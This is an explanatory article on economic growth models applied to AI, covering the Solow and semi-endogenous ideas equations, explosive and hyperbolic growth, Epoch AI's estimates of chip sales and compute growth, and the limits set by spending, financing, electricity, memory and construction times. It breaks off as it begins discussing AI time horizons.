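# Economic growth models of AI-driven expansion in compute and output

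## What is a growth model, and what does AI change in it?

An economic growth model is a small set of equations that links an economy's output to its inputs, which are workers, machines and buildings, and technology. Economists usually measure output as gross domestic product (GDP), the value of the goods and services a country makes in a year, or as gross world product for the whole world. The modeller chooses which inputs the equations will explain and which to take from outside the model, for example from a United Nations population forecast. Much of the theory grew out of attempts to explain why growth in rich countries has been so steady. In *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2021) puts growth in US GDP per person at around 2 percent a year for the past 150 years.

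Economists and AI forecasters now use the same kind of equations to ask what happens to that figure when AI takes over work from people. Their answers differ widely. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) contrasts the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to add less than 2 percent to US GDP over ten years, with forecasters who find it plausible that world output will grow by more than 30 percent a year. Much of the gap comes from different assumptions about a few quantities in the equations, so it helps to build the equations up slowly.

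### Growth rates and doubling times

A growth rate is easier to picture as a doubling time, the time a quantity takes to double at its current rate of growth.

| Growth per year | Doubling time | Size after ten years, starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.2 |
| 5% | 14 years | 1.6 |
| 15% | 5 years | 4 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 14 |
| 100% | 1 year | 1,024 |

World output currently doubles every 20 to 30 years, according to Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder that has published research on AI and growth.

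Economists often estimate doubling time in years by dividing 70 by the percentage growth rate, a shortcut called the rule of 70. It works well at 2 percent, but at 100 percent it gives 0.7 years instead of 1, because it treats growth as compounding continuously rather than once a year. The difference matters for computing. Jones uses the rule to convert Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip every two years, into growth of 35 percent a year. Measured from one year to the next, the same trend is 41 percent.

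### Machines and a fixed workforce

The usual starting point is the model that Robert Solow published in 1956, which in its most common form gives output as

Y = A·K^α·L^(1−α)

Here Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings, computers), L is labour, and A is total factor productivity (TFP), the usual measure of technology. TFP is output per combined unit of labour and capital. An equation that relates inputs to output is called a production function. The exponent α sets how strongly output responds to capital. In a competitive economy, α also equals the share of income that goes to the owners of capital. *Economic growth under transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2020) puts this share at about a third across the developed world.

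An economy with 100 workers, 100 machines, A = 1 and α = 1/3 produces 100 units. If the workers and machines both double, output doubles, since the economy could build a copy of every factory. If only machines are added, the second hundred raises output to 126, the third to 144 and the fourth to 159, so the gains shrink from 26 to 18 to 15. Doubling output this way takes 800 machines in total. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, offers the intuition that once every worker is busy running the existing machines, another machine adds very little.

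These diminishing returns eventually stop growth. Suppose the economy invests 20 percent of its output in new machines and 5 percent of its machines wear out each year. At the start it has 100 machines, builds 20 and loses 5, so the stock grows. At 800 machines it produces 200 units, builds 40 machines and loses 40, so the stock stops growing. Investing a larger share of output would only raise the level at which growth stops.

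With a fixed workforce, lasting growth has to come from A. If A grows at a rate g, output per worker eventually grows at g/(1−α), which is 1.5 times g in the example, because some of the extra output is invested in more machines.

The exponent α can also be read as the share of tasks, weighted by importance, that machines do. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, starts from a 1998 model by Joseph Zeira in which production consists of many tasks, and people do each one until it can be automated. If AI automates more tasks, α rises. An increase from a third to a half would raise the multiplier on g from 1.5 to 2.

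### Where better technology comes from

In the Solow model, A rises for reasons outside the equations. Later theories attribute the rise to research, starting from the observation that any number of people can use an idea at once. Jones points out that a million workers need a million computers, but somebody has to write the spreadsheet program only once. Similarly, you could double output by copying the factories and the workforce and using the same blueprints. If you also improved the blueprints, output would more than double, which economists call increasing returns to scale.

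How fast do the blueprints improve? The semi-endogenous theory of growth, which Jones introduced in 1995, answers with one equation:

dA/dt = R^λ·A^(1−β)

The left side is the speed at which technology improves, and R is research effort, which for most of history has meant the number of researchers. The exponent λ allows for duplication. With λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and with λ below 1 they get in each other's way. The exponent β measures diminishing returns to research, and dividing both sides by A makes its role clearer:

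growth rate of A = R^λ·A^(−β)

If the number of researchers stays the same, the growth rate of technology is proportional to its level raised to the power −β. With β = 0, a fixed team of researchers could keep technology growing exponentially forever. With β = 1, the same team's growth rate halves each time technology doubles.

Jones reviews his work with Nicholas Bloom, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, which estimated β at about 3 for the US economy as a whole and 0.2 for computer chips. If λ is 1, an economy with β = 3 needs eight times as many researchers to keep its growth rate after technology doubles, while the chip industry needs about 15 percent more. That increase compounds with each doubling, and by the end of the data the industry was putting in 18 times the research effort of the early 1970s to get the same doubling of chip density.

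I'd-like-to-know-more caution is due here about what the record can pin down.

The estimates of β assume that λ is 1, but the data determine only the ratio of β to λ. If progress is slow despite a growing number of researchers, ideas may have become harder to find, or researchers may have increasingly duplicated each other's work.

On either reading, steady growth needs ever more research effort. In the long run A grows at λ·n/β, where n is the growth rate of the number of researchers. Suppose λ = 1, β = 3, and the number of researchers can grow only as fast as the population, at 1 percent a year. Technology then grows by a third of a percent a year. The United States has grown much faster than that, but Jones attributes more than 80 percent of its growth since the 1950s to changes that can't go on forever, such as longer schooling and a rising share of people in research. He therefore thinks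 growth could slow markedly, unless something other than people can do the research.

### How easily one input replaces another

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input or task replaces another. If machines become 1 percent cheaper relative to labour, firms raise the ratio of machines to workers by σ percent.

Trammell and Korinek illustrate the elasticity of substitution, σ, with consumer goods. Food and other goods are poor substitutes, so σ is below 1. When food was scarce, people spent a large share of their income on it, and that share shrank as food became plentiful. Factory-made goods are good substitutes for handmade ones, so σ is above 1, and people spent a larger share of their income on factory goods as those became plentiful. Left and right shoes are the limiting case, with σ = 0, because extra left shoes are useless without right ones.

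The effect of adding machines on growth depends on whether σ, the elasticity of substitution between machines and workers, is above or below 1. Suppose machines and workers have equal weight in production, and the number of machines rises 100-fold while the number of workers stays fixed. With σ = 0.5, output slightly less than doubles, and no number of machines could double it. With σ = 1, output rises tenfold. With σ = 2, it rises thirtyfold, and beyond that point it grows almost in proportion to the number of machines, so investment alone can sustain growth.

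The Solow production function above assumes σ = 1. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a newer version of the same survey, puts the σ between capital and labour today at no more than 1, so the function makes machines at least as easy to substitute for labour as they are now. The assumption also fits the history of automation poorly. If machines had taken over a growing share of tasks with σ = 1, both the growth rate and capital's share of income should have risen through the twentieth century, and for most of it neither did. Aghion and colleagues explain this with a σ below 1 between tasks, which makes growth depend on weak links, the essential tasks that improve slowly.

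### A workforce that factories can build

In all the equations so far, L and R count people, and investment can't produce people. But if AI lets machines do tasks that only people could do before, the economy can manufacture part of its workforce. Davidson calls such an input "accumulable", meaning that more output leads to more of the input, which leads to more output.

Suppose AI systems can do all of the workers' tasks in the earlier economy with 100 workers and 100 machines. For simplicity, assume that an AI worker costs as much as a machine and wears out as fast, and that the economy splits its investment evenly between the two. With 100 AI workers and 100 machines, it produces 100 units, invests 20 and loses 10 to wear, so its combined stock of 200 grows by 5 percent. With 800 of each, it produces 800, invests 160 and loses 80, so the stock still grows by 5 percent. The economy therefore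 no longer hits the ceiling, even though A hasn't improved.

The 5 percent comes only from the made-up costs. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) presents a model with the same structure, in which the pace of growth depends heavily on the cost of the chips and electricity needed to do one person's work. When AI workers are cheaper, the same investment buys more of them. If technology also improves, each round of investment yields more than the last.

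AI can enter the research equation in the same way, as part of R. The relevant quantity is effective compute, which is compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software. Compute is the capacity of chips to carry out the calculations that train and run AI systems. Twice as many chips running software that needs half as many calculations for the same work gives four times the effective compute. Trammell and Korinek estimate that the stock of Nvidia AI chips in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The estimate assumes software as capable and efficient as the human brain, which they take to perform about 10^15 calculations a second.

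Better AI software means more virtual researchers, who improve the software further. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, adds this feedback to the ideas equation. In his version, A is software efficiency alone, AI does all the research, and the number of chips is fixed. Research effort is then proportional to A, so the exponent on A rises from 1−β to 1+λ−β. Ord notes that this describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour and leaves out any gain in how intelligent each system is.

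The step also depends much more on λ than past growth did. The standard equation assumes that each doubling of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. We have experience with ten million researchers, but not with ten billion. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that the assumption is implausible, because extra researchers help only as far as someone can divide the work into useful pieces and combine the results.

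### Exponential, hyperbolic and explosive growth

The exponent on A determines the shape of growth. Ord writes the general case as dA/dt = k·A^r. With r = 1, growth is exponential, so the growth rate is constant and every doubling takes the same time. With r below 1, the growth rate falls as A rises. With r above 1, growth is hyperbolic. The growth rate rises as A rises, and A becomes infinite in the equation at a finite date.

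When r = 2, doubling A also doubles its growth rate, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, the second takes six months, the third three months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings fit into two years, so A reaches infinity after two years.

The model can be useful even if A never becomes infinite. Ord compares it to exponential growth in biology, which often describes the start of a process well before a plateau. A hyperbola could likewise fit a period of real history before some limit takes over. In Jones's example of a limit, there is a best possible idea. Technology stops improving once researchers find it, but a fully automated economy keeps growing exponentially by building more machines. The equation with A^r also can't represent a growth rate that rises forever while A stays finite at every date, which is what happens if dA/dt = A·log A.

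Davidson uses "explosive growth" to mean growth of world output above 30 percent a year, roughly ten times the present rate. Erdil and Besiroglu use nearly the same threshold, but require output to exceed its previous peak by 30 percent, so that a rebound from a disaster doesn't count. Because the term refers to speed, an economy that grew at a constant 40 percent a year would qualify even though its growth wouldn't be hyperbolic. Growth could also be hyperbolic but far too slow to be explosive, for example if its rate rose from 0.1 to 0.2 percent over some centuries.

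Researchers use "explosive" in both senses. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) uses it for growth that is faster than exponential, whatever its rate. Its lead author, Tom Davidson, also wrote the 2021 report with the 30 percent threshold, so readers can't tell which meaning applies from the author's name.

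## How fast has AI computing capacity been growing?

AI computing capacity is already growing much faster than 30 percent a year, the rate that would count as explosive growth for economic output. The fullest public data on this growth come from Epoch AI, a research institute. In October 2026 it estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In January 2026 it had estimated growth since 2022 at 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months. Over five years, the slower rate multiplies capacity by 98 and the faster one by 391, so a growth model's results can depend heavily on which rate it uses.

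### From company accounts to chip counts

Chip companies rarely publish exact sales, so Epoch AI estimates them. Its *Methodology* explains how it does this for each company. Nvidia's chips provide more than 60 percent of the total computing power. To estimate their sales, Epoch starts with the quarterly revenue Nvidia reports for computing hardware. It splits this revenue between chip models, mostly using what Nvidia tells investors, and divides each model's revenue by its estimated price. For example, if a chip costs $25,000, revenue of $25 billion means a million chips were sold.

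Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that by October 2025 the company had shipped, excluding China, 4 million chips of its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million of the next generation, Blackwell. Epoch's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. The Blackwell gap is too large for rounding to explain. Epoch suggests that its Blackwell prices may be slightly too high, or that it may have assigned too much revenue to the older chips.

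Epoch has less evidence for other companies. Google designs its own chips, called TPUs, and buys them through the chip company Broadcom, so Epoch works from Broadcom's statements about revenue and an estimate of what each chip costs to make. It relies mainly on one company disclosure for Amazon and on outside analysts for Huawei.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* adds up different chips by converting them to H100-equivalents. It divides each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's. (8-bit operations are calculations on low-precision numbers, which are good enough for much AI work.) Google's TPU v7 has about 2.3 times the H100's peak rate, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. These rates come from chip specifications, and real performance can differ.

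Epoch's 90 percent range for a single chip model in a single quarter typically spans a factor of two. The growth rate is less uncertain because errors that stay constant over time cancel out. If all of Epoch's price estimates were 10 percent too high, it would undercount chips by the same proportion in every quarter, and the growth rate wouldn't change. But if it overestimated only the newest chips' prices, it would underestimate growth.

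### Fitting a line to the logarithm

A quantity that grows exponentially follows a straight line once you take its logarithm. Epoch therefore fits

ln C = a + b·t

where C is the number of H100-equivalents that companies sell in a quarter and t is time in years. The slope b gives the growth factor per year, e^b, and the doubling time, ln 2 / b. In the January estimate b is about 1.19, which corresponds to 3.3-fold growth and a doubling time of 0.58 years, or seven months.

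The 90 percent confidence interval for that estimate runs from 2.7-fold to 4.1-fold growth a year, or a doubling time of eight months down to six. Epoch calculates the interval from the standard error of the slope, which depends on how far the quarterly figures scatter around the fitted line. It doesn't allow for errors that tilt the whole line, such as a wrong price for the newest chips. It also assumes a single growth rate for the whole period, which Epoch's own data make doubtful.

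### How the choice of window changes the answer

Here are the sales for each third quarter in the January data, in H100-equivalents. The last two columns cover Nvidia alone.

| Third quarter | All companies covered | Growth over a year | Nvidia | Growth over a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 74,000 | | 74,000 | |
| 2023 | 394,000 | 5.3× | 343,000 | 4.6× |
| 2024 | 1.36 million | 3.5× | 832,000 | 2.4× |
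| 2025 | 3.89 million | 2.9× | 2.37 million | 2.9× |

A trend line that starts in 2022 averages the boom of 2023 with the slower growth that followed. Starting the line in 2024, with the same January data up to September 2025, gives growth of 2.7-fold a year, a doubling time of a little over eight months. That is already close to the October estimate, so most of the drop from 3.3-fold to 2.5-fold comes from the later starting date and little from anything that happened in 2026.

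The estimate also depends on where the window ends, because the January data contain only part of the sales for the last quarter of 2025. A line from the start of 2022 to September 2025 rises about 3.9-fold a year, and including the partial quarter without adjustment lowers that to about 3.4. In describing its fit, Epoch doesn't say how it handled the partial quarter, so 3.3 may be too low for the period it covers.

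The data also cover more companies over time, with Google added in late 2022 and Amazon, AMD and Huawei in 2024. Epoch expects the missing early data to have a minimal effect on the trend, because it estimates that the companies added in 2024 made up less than 10 percent of production at the start of that year. But in its own table, they account for about a quarter of the H100-equivalents in the first quarter of 2024. Adding them makes growth between 2023 and 2024 look faster than it was. The Nvidia columns are useful because they avoid this problem. Nvidia's growth fell sharply after 2023 and then picked up when Blackwell arrived, while the figures for all companies show a steady decline in growth.

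Juniewicz and You (2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, put growth at roughly sixfold in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 met the demand that followed ChatGPT and GPT-4. They find some evidence that growth slowed further within the period since 2024, but it isn't statistically significant, meaning that ordinary variation around a constant rate could have produced it. With only about ten quarters of data, the test could easily miss a real slowdown, so the result doesn't show that growth has been steady either.

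Epoch also suggests that the recent figures may reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had started shipping its next generation, Rubin, but had recorded no revenue from it by the end of its fiscal quarter in July 2026. Growth picked up when Blackwell arrived, which makes this explanation plausible. Meanwhile, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips* overview, Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs doubled between Broadcom's second and third fiscal quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents. The number of chips rose by only about 65 percent, and the rest of the increase came from a shift to more powerful TPUs.

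### New chips and installed chips

All these rates describe the flow of new chips, but a growth model usually needs the stock, meaning all the chips in existence. In Solow model terms, chip sales are investment and installed chips are capital.

Suppose companies sell 100 chips in the first year and sales grow 2.5-fold a year.

| Year | New chips | Total stock | Growth of the stock |
|---|---|---|---|
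| 1 | 100 | 100 | |
| 2 | 250 | 350 | 3.5× |
| 3 | 625 | 975 | 2.8× |
| 4 | 1,563 | 2,538 | 2.6× |

The stock's growth rate approaches that of sales but takes a few years to get there. If sales then stayed at 1,563 in the fifth year, the stock would still grow by 62 percent. A slowdown in sales therefore affects the stock with a delay.

Similarly, the stock of real AI chips grew 3.3-fold between September 2024 and September 2025, while quarterly sales grew 2.9-fold. Adding up the January data gives a stock of about 5 million H100-equivalents at the start of that period and 16.5 million at the end. The later figure is consistent with the total of more than 15 million in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*.

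These totals include chips that owners have since retired and chips still waiting for installation, so the capacity in use is somewhat smaller. Epoch thinks an Nvidia chip probably lasts three to six years. Retirements make little difference for now, because chips from before October 2023 make up only 6 percent of the September 2025 stock. If sales levelled off, old chips would become a much larger share of the stock, and retiring them would start to limit its growth, as worn-out machines limit the growth of capital in the Solow model.

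### Why capacity to run AI agents grew faster

H100-equivalents measure how fast chips can calculate, but running an AI system also takes memory and fast connections. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* measures the capacity to run AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps and use tools such as a web browser. In the year to mid-2026, this capacity grew 4.6-fold across all chips sold to date, while their 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. Newer chips account for most of the difference, and Epoch expects the pace to slow.

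A language model works in two stages. It first processes the text it receives, many words at once, so the speed of calculation is usually the limit. It then writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory again, so memory speed is often the limit, and faster calculation then helps little.

Memory matters even more for AI agents. According to Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models and hardware, tool results typically make an agent's input very long, each output is only a few hundred tokens, and every step starts with the same text. A system can store its earlier work on that text instead of repeating it, but this takes up memory. Large models also run across many chips, which have to exchange data quickly. The index in Li (2026), *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, accounts for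 both memory and communication between chips.

The older measure doesn't account for differences in memory. Epoch counts Nvidia's B200 and B300 as about 2.5 H100-equivalents each, although the B300 has roughly 100 gigabytes more memory. When buyers switch from the B200 to the B300, 8-bit compute per chip stays the same, even if the B300 can serve more agents.

If both measures of the stock start the year at 1, the new chips add 1.6 units of compute and 3.6 units of capacity to run agents by the end of the year. Assuming the old chips perform as before, the new ones have roughly 3.6/1.6, or 2.25, times as much agent capacity per unit of compute as the old stock. A model that counts AI workers by raw calculations per second, as Trammell and Korinek do for their virtual researchers, omits this gain.

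### Training runs, prices and software

The compute used in the largest training runs has grown faster than the supply of chips. Epoch AI estimates that it has grown about fivefold a year for leading language models since 2020, with a 90 percent interval of fourfold to sixfold. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives 4.1-fold a year since 2010 for the most notable AI models, a group that also includes image generators and systems that predict protein structure. When Epoch AI made the fivefold estimate, the largest known run was Grok 4, a 2025 model that took about 5×10^26 calculations to train, so the estimate may not reflect the training runs of 2026.

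Price-performance, the computing capacity that a dollar of hardware buys, has improved much more slowly. Epoch's January data imply that Nvidia's customers paid about $37,000 per H100-equivalent in the third quarter of 2022 and $16,600 three years later. Price-performance therefore improved about 1.3-fold a year, doubling every 2.6 years, though Epoch's price ranges for individual chips are consistent with anything from 1.2-fold to 1.5-fold a year. These prices leave out most of the cost of servers, networks and buildings, so they don't show how fast the cost of a whole data centre has fallen.

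Over the same three years, customers' quarterly spending on Nvidia's chips rose 14-fold, from $2.7 billion to $39 billion. Spending grew 2.4-fold a year and price-performance 1.3-fold, which together give the 3.2-fold yearly growth in Nvidia's computing power. Most of the growth came from higher spending, so the trend depends heavily on whether buyers can keep increasing it.

Algorithmic efficiency is harder to measure. The usual measure is how much less compute it takes to reach the same performance as before. The Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, reports that the compute needed halves every 8 months, with a 95 percent interval of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, efficiency multiplies by 2.8 each year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3.

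The cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen even faster. Epoch AI finds that the rate of decline varies with the level of performance, from 9-fold to 900-fold a year. Cheaper hardware and lower profits for sellers can also reduce the cost, so the whole decline can't be attributed to better software.

### Combining the rates

Multiplying these rates together would overstate AI progress because some of them overlap. Multiplying 2.5-fold growth in new computing capacity, 1.3-fold in price-performance and 2.8-fold in software efficiency gives about ninefold growth a year, but this counts price-performance twice, since cheaper computing is one reason buyers get more capacity each year. The 4.6-fold growth in agent capacity likewise already includes the 2.6-fold growth in compute.

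Effective compute is defined as compute multiplied by software efficiency, so multiplying their growth rates is valid in principle. For the largest training runs, 5 times 2.8 gives 14-fold growth a year. The low ends of the two ranges give 7-fold growth and the high ends 32-fold. Both estimates are unlikely to be wrong by that much in the same direction, so the uncertainty is probably narrower. Still, after three years of growth at the low and high rates, the results would differ by a factor of more than 80.

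The software figure also comes from training, and the same rate may not apply to running agents. Chip growth and software progress are also linked. Epoch describes the quantity of AI chips as a key factor in the field's ability to do research, so slower chip growth might also slow software progress. A forecast that changes one rate and keeps the other at its historical value assumes that this link is weak.

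Some fast-growing series reflect a few users taking a larger share of the chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, faster than the world's stock. Epoch AI also reports that the record for the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Neither rate measures the growth of the world's total, and neither can exceed it forever. If the largest training run kept growing fivefold a year while the stock grew 2.5-fold, the run's share would double every year. A run that started at 1 percent of the annual capacity of the world's AI chips would need all of it within seven years.

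## How long can AI compute keep doubling at this pace?

Sales of AI compute grow when buyers spend more or when price-performance improves. Engineers can keep improving price-performance for years without anyone spending more, but the size of the economy eventually limits spending.

### Spending and price-performance

Epoch AI estimates that chip price-performance has grown 49 percent a year since 2023 (with a 90 percent interval of 36 to 66 percent), doubling every 1.7 years. That is faster than the 30 percent a year in the previous section, which covered only Nvidia's chips and started in 2022. The newer estimate covers 24 chips from several companies, corrects for inflation and uses a different measure of performance. Dividing the 2.5-fold annual growth in new compute by 1.49 implies that spending grows about 1.7-fold a year.

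Adding up Epoch's quarterly data, in 2025 dollars, gives a less even picture:

| Year | Spending on AI chips | Growth in spending | Growth in price-performance | Growth in compute sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $39 billion | | | |
| 2024 | $120 billion | 3.1× | 1.23× | 3.8× |
| 2025 | $196 billion | 1.6× | 1.91× | 3.1× |

In 2024 companies mostly bought the same H100-type chips as the year before, but spent three times as much. In 2025 spending grew much more slowly, and the switch to Nvidia's Blackwell chips made up for most of the slowdown. The 49 percent trend depends heavily on that one new chip generation, and the next could easily bring a larger or smaller improvement.

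### How much companies spend on AI now

Capital expenditure, or capex, covers buildings, power equipment and networks as well as chips. Most AI capex comes from a few large cloud companies, often called hyperscalers. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* puts their capex at $241 billion in 2024, $416 billion in 2025 and $777 billion in 2026, which is growth of 1.8-fold a year. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports higher figures from the research firm TrendForce, which counts nine companies, four of them Chinese. TrendForce expects them to spend $957 billion in 2026, more than double the 2025 total, and over $1.5 trillion in 2027.

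Some of this money is not spent on AI. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) projects that AI capex across all companies will approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1 percent of world output.

Forecasts for later years differ a lot. The consensus in Vanguard's data is that spending will level off at $1.1 to $1.2 trillion a year from 2027 to 2030. If it does, and price-performance keeps improving by 45 percent a year (Epoch's rate before correcting for inflation), companies would buy about three times as much compute in 2030 as in 2027. Growth of 2.5-fold a year would give nearly 16 times as much. Neither path warrants confidence, since analysts' recent forecasts have been far too low even for the current year. According to The Next Web (2026), their consensus for 2026 AI capex rose from $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July.

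### When spending stops rising as a share of output

Suppose AI spending starts at 1 percent of world output and grows 1.8-fold a year, while output grows 3 percent a year. AI's share of output then grows by a factor of 1.8/1.03, or about 1.75, each year. It reaches 9.3 percent after four years and 10 percent shortly after that.

Nobody knows where the share would stop rising, but the ceiling doesn't much affect how soon the share would get there. Spending would reach 3 percent in two years and 20 percent in a little over five.

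After that, spending can grow only as fast as output, and sales of compute only as fast as output times price-performance:

| Growth of world output | Growth of price-performance | Growth of compute sales | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 1.3× | 1.3× | 28 months |
| 3% a year | 1.49× | 1.5× | 19 months |
| 30% a year | 1.49× | 1.9× | 13 months |
| 68% a year | 1.49× | 2.5× | 9 months |

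If compute's share of output stayed constant, compute sales would grow more slowly than they do today even if AI pushed output growth to 30 percent a year, the threshold for explosive growth. Keeping the present pace would require output to grow 68 percent a year. A limit on the share therefore limits how fast compute can grow, but not how much compute there can eventually be. The installed stock would keep growing faster than sales for a few years, for the reasons given in the previous section.

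The largest AI companies can exceed this cap for a while by taking a bigger share of the world's chips. Epoch estimates that Anthropic and OpenAI together used 15 to 20 percent of working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they started at 20 percent and quadrupled their compute each year while the world's stock tripled, they would have about 80 percent within five years.

### Whether companies can raise the money

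Spending may hit a financial limit well before it reaches 10 percent of output. Epoch AI compares the capex of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle with their operating cash flow, the cash their businesses generate before investment. Capex has grown about 70 percent a year and cash flow about 23 percent. If both trends continue, capex will overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026, and two years later the companies would need savings or outside money for almost half of their capex.

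Lenders have so far been willing to finance AI compute on a large scale. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind a building programme that Anthropic announced when its revenue was below $9 billion a year. About $35 billion pays for Google's TPU chips and $15 billion for five data centres. Broadcom guarantees most of the chip debt, and Google supports the rent on the data centres. Investors accepted 5.75 percent interest on the largest guaranteed portion but wanted 8.5 percent on a smaller, unguaranteed portion that also ranks lower for repayment if the borrower defaults.

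Epoch concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit, but The Information calls capital the primary bottleneck, citing an estimate by Nvidia's chief executive that a gigawatt of capacity can cost as much as $50 billion. Its discussion drew on executives of smaller cloud companies, who may find it harder to borrow than a customer with Google's backing. The Anthropic case shows that large sums are available on good terms when a supplier takes on much of the risk. It is weaker evidence that a build-out several times larger could be financed, because Google and Broadcom can't guarantee unlimited debt.

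### Electricity

Physical shortages mostly delay growth, since companies can build more power plants and chip factories given enough time. *AI in 2030*, a report that Google DeepMind commissioned from Epoch AI, concludes that they can probably build fast enough to keep current trends going until 2030.

Electricity looks like the hardest of these problems at a single site. The power needed for the largest training runs has grown 2.1-fold a year and at that rate would reach about 10 gigawatts by 2030, more than all but the largest power plants generate. But developers can spread a training run over several data centres and add solar panels with batteries or gas turbines that don't depend on the grid. The report's projections put AI at 1.2 to 2.4 percent of world electricity demand in 2030, a share small enough that it is unlikely to cap compute by then.

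Newer evidence fits this view. TechInsights' *Hyperscaler Quarterly Earnings Takeaways Q3 2025* (2025) warned that power constraints could delay new capacity. But according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record power capacity of a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, slightly faster than the trend in the 2030 report. The largest sites now approach one gigawatt, so at that pace a site would reach 10 gigawatts in about three years.

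### Chips and memory

*AI in 2030* expects the installed capacity of leading AI chips to grow 2.3-fold a year, more slowly than the 4- to 5-fold annual growth it projects for compute in the largest training runs. It reconciles the two by noting that a leading run used only about 2.5 percent of installed capacity. But after five years at these rates, that share would reach 40 percent if training compute grew fourfold a year and exceed 100 percent if it grew fivefold. Sustaining fivefold growth would therefore require chip supply to grow faster than the report expects. Supply did grow faster in 2025, when the world's stock of chips roughly tripled.

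Long-range estimates of chip supply are very uncertain. Epoch AI's 2024 *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimated that between 20 million and 400 million H100-equivalents could be available for a training run by the end of the decade. The high estimate is 20 times the low one, a gap equal to more than three years of growth at 2.5-fold a year.

Epoch AI's *Data Insights* identifies two bottlenecks in AI chip production in 2025: high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which joins that memory to the part of the chip that does the calculations. The calculating part was not in short supply. Memory was still scarce in 2026. The Federal Reserve (2026) described high-bandwidth memory as becoming a binding constraint, and noted that Samsung and SK Hynix supply about 70 percent of the world's DRAM, which includes high-bandwidth memory. Techzine's *Quarterly results* reports that Samsung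 expects the gap between supply and demand for AI memory to widen in 2027.

A memory shortage also slows growth in the amount of compute each dollar buys. EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026) attributes part of the expected rise in server revenue to more expensive components, which raise the price of each server rack. If spending grows 60 percent in 2027 and price-performance improves by 45 percent, the amount of compute sold grows 2.3-fold. If expensive memory holds the improvement to 20 percent, it grows only 1.9-fold. But high prices give memory makers a strong reason to expand production, so this looks like a delay of some years.

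The technology may impose a firmer limit. *AI in 2030* cites theoretical work suggesting that hardware could still improve at least 50-fold. If the same bound applied to price-performance, growth of 1.49-fold a year would reach it in about ten years, so this limit wouldn't stop growth before 2030.

### Construction time and local opposition

A fixed construction time delays growth but doesn't slow it, because companies can order the next data centre before they finish the last. Construction times do slow growth if they get longer as projects get bigger, or if investors wait for results before they pay for the next project.

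Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that both conditions hold. It estimates how long an AI company has to wait at each scale of investment:

| Investment in compute | What the company waits for | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rented chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Delivery of chips | About 6 months |
| $3 billion | A data centre | 1–2 years |
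| $10–30 billion | A very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | A major upgrade of a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | A new chip factory | 4–5 years |

If investors increase a company's compute tenfold at a time and wait for each step to pay off, investment grows 3.2-fold a year when a step takes two years, but only 1.6-fold when it takes five. Epoch's best guess is that each tenfold increase adds about a year to the lead time, which would move the first trillion-dollar cluster from around 2030 to around 2035. Epoch also considers a much smaller effect plausible.

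So far the slowdown hasn't appeared. The article put OpenAI's growth in compute spending at 2.2-fold a year, but Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (November 2026) puts it at threefold for OpenAI and fourfold for Anthropic. Construction has also been quick. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the time to build a gigawatt data centre at about two years. It projects that Meta's Hyperion site will have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, while the lead-times article gave a date of late 2029 or 2030 for the site, though the two dates may refer to different phases. The longest delays in the table, for new chip factories, would matter only at a larger scale than companies have reached.

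Local opposition can lengthen these delays, because a data centre needs permits and a grid connection. Epoch's study of Anthropic's financing stresses that a site with power and permits is worth far more than an empty plot. It also stresses that Anthropic sped up its programme by using several developers in different places. If one town refuses a data centre, it may just be built elsewhere. If many places refused at once, approved sites would become scarcer and more expensive. *AI in 2030* counts tight regulation among the most credible reasons for the trend to break.

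### How slower compute growth would delay AI capabilities

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate how a slowdown in compute growth would affect the abilities of AI agents. They measure ability by time horizon, which is the time humans need to do the software tasks that an agent completes with a given success rate. The evaluation organisation METR found that the time horizon at 50 percent success doubled every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

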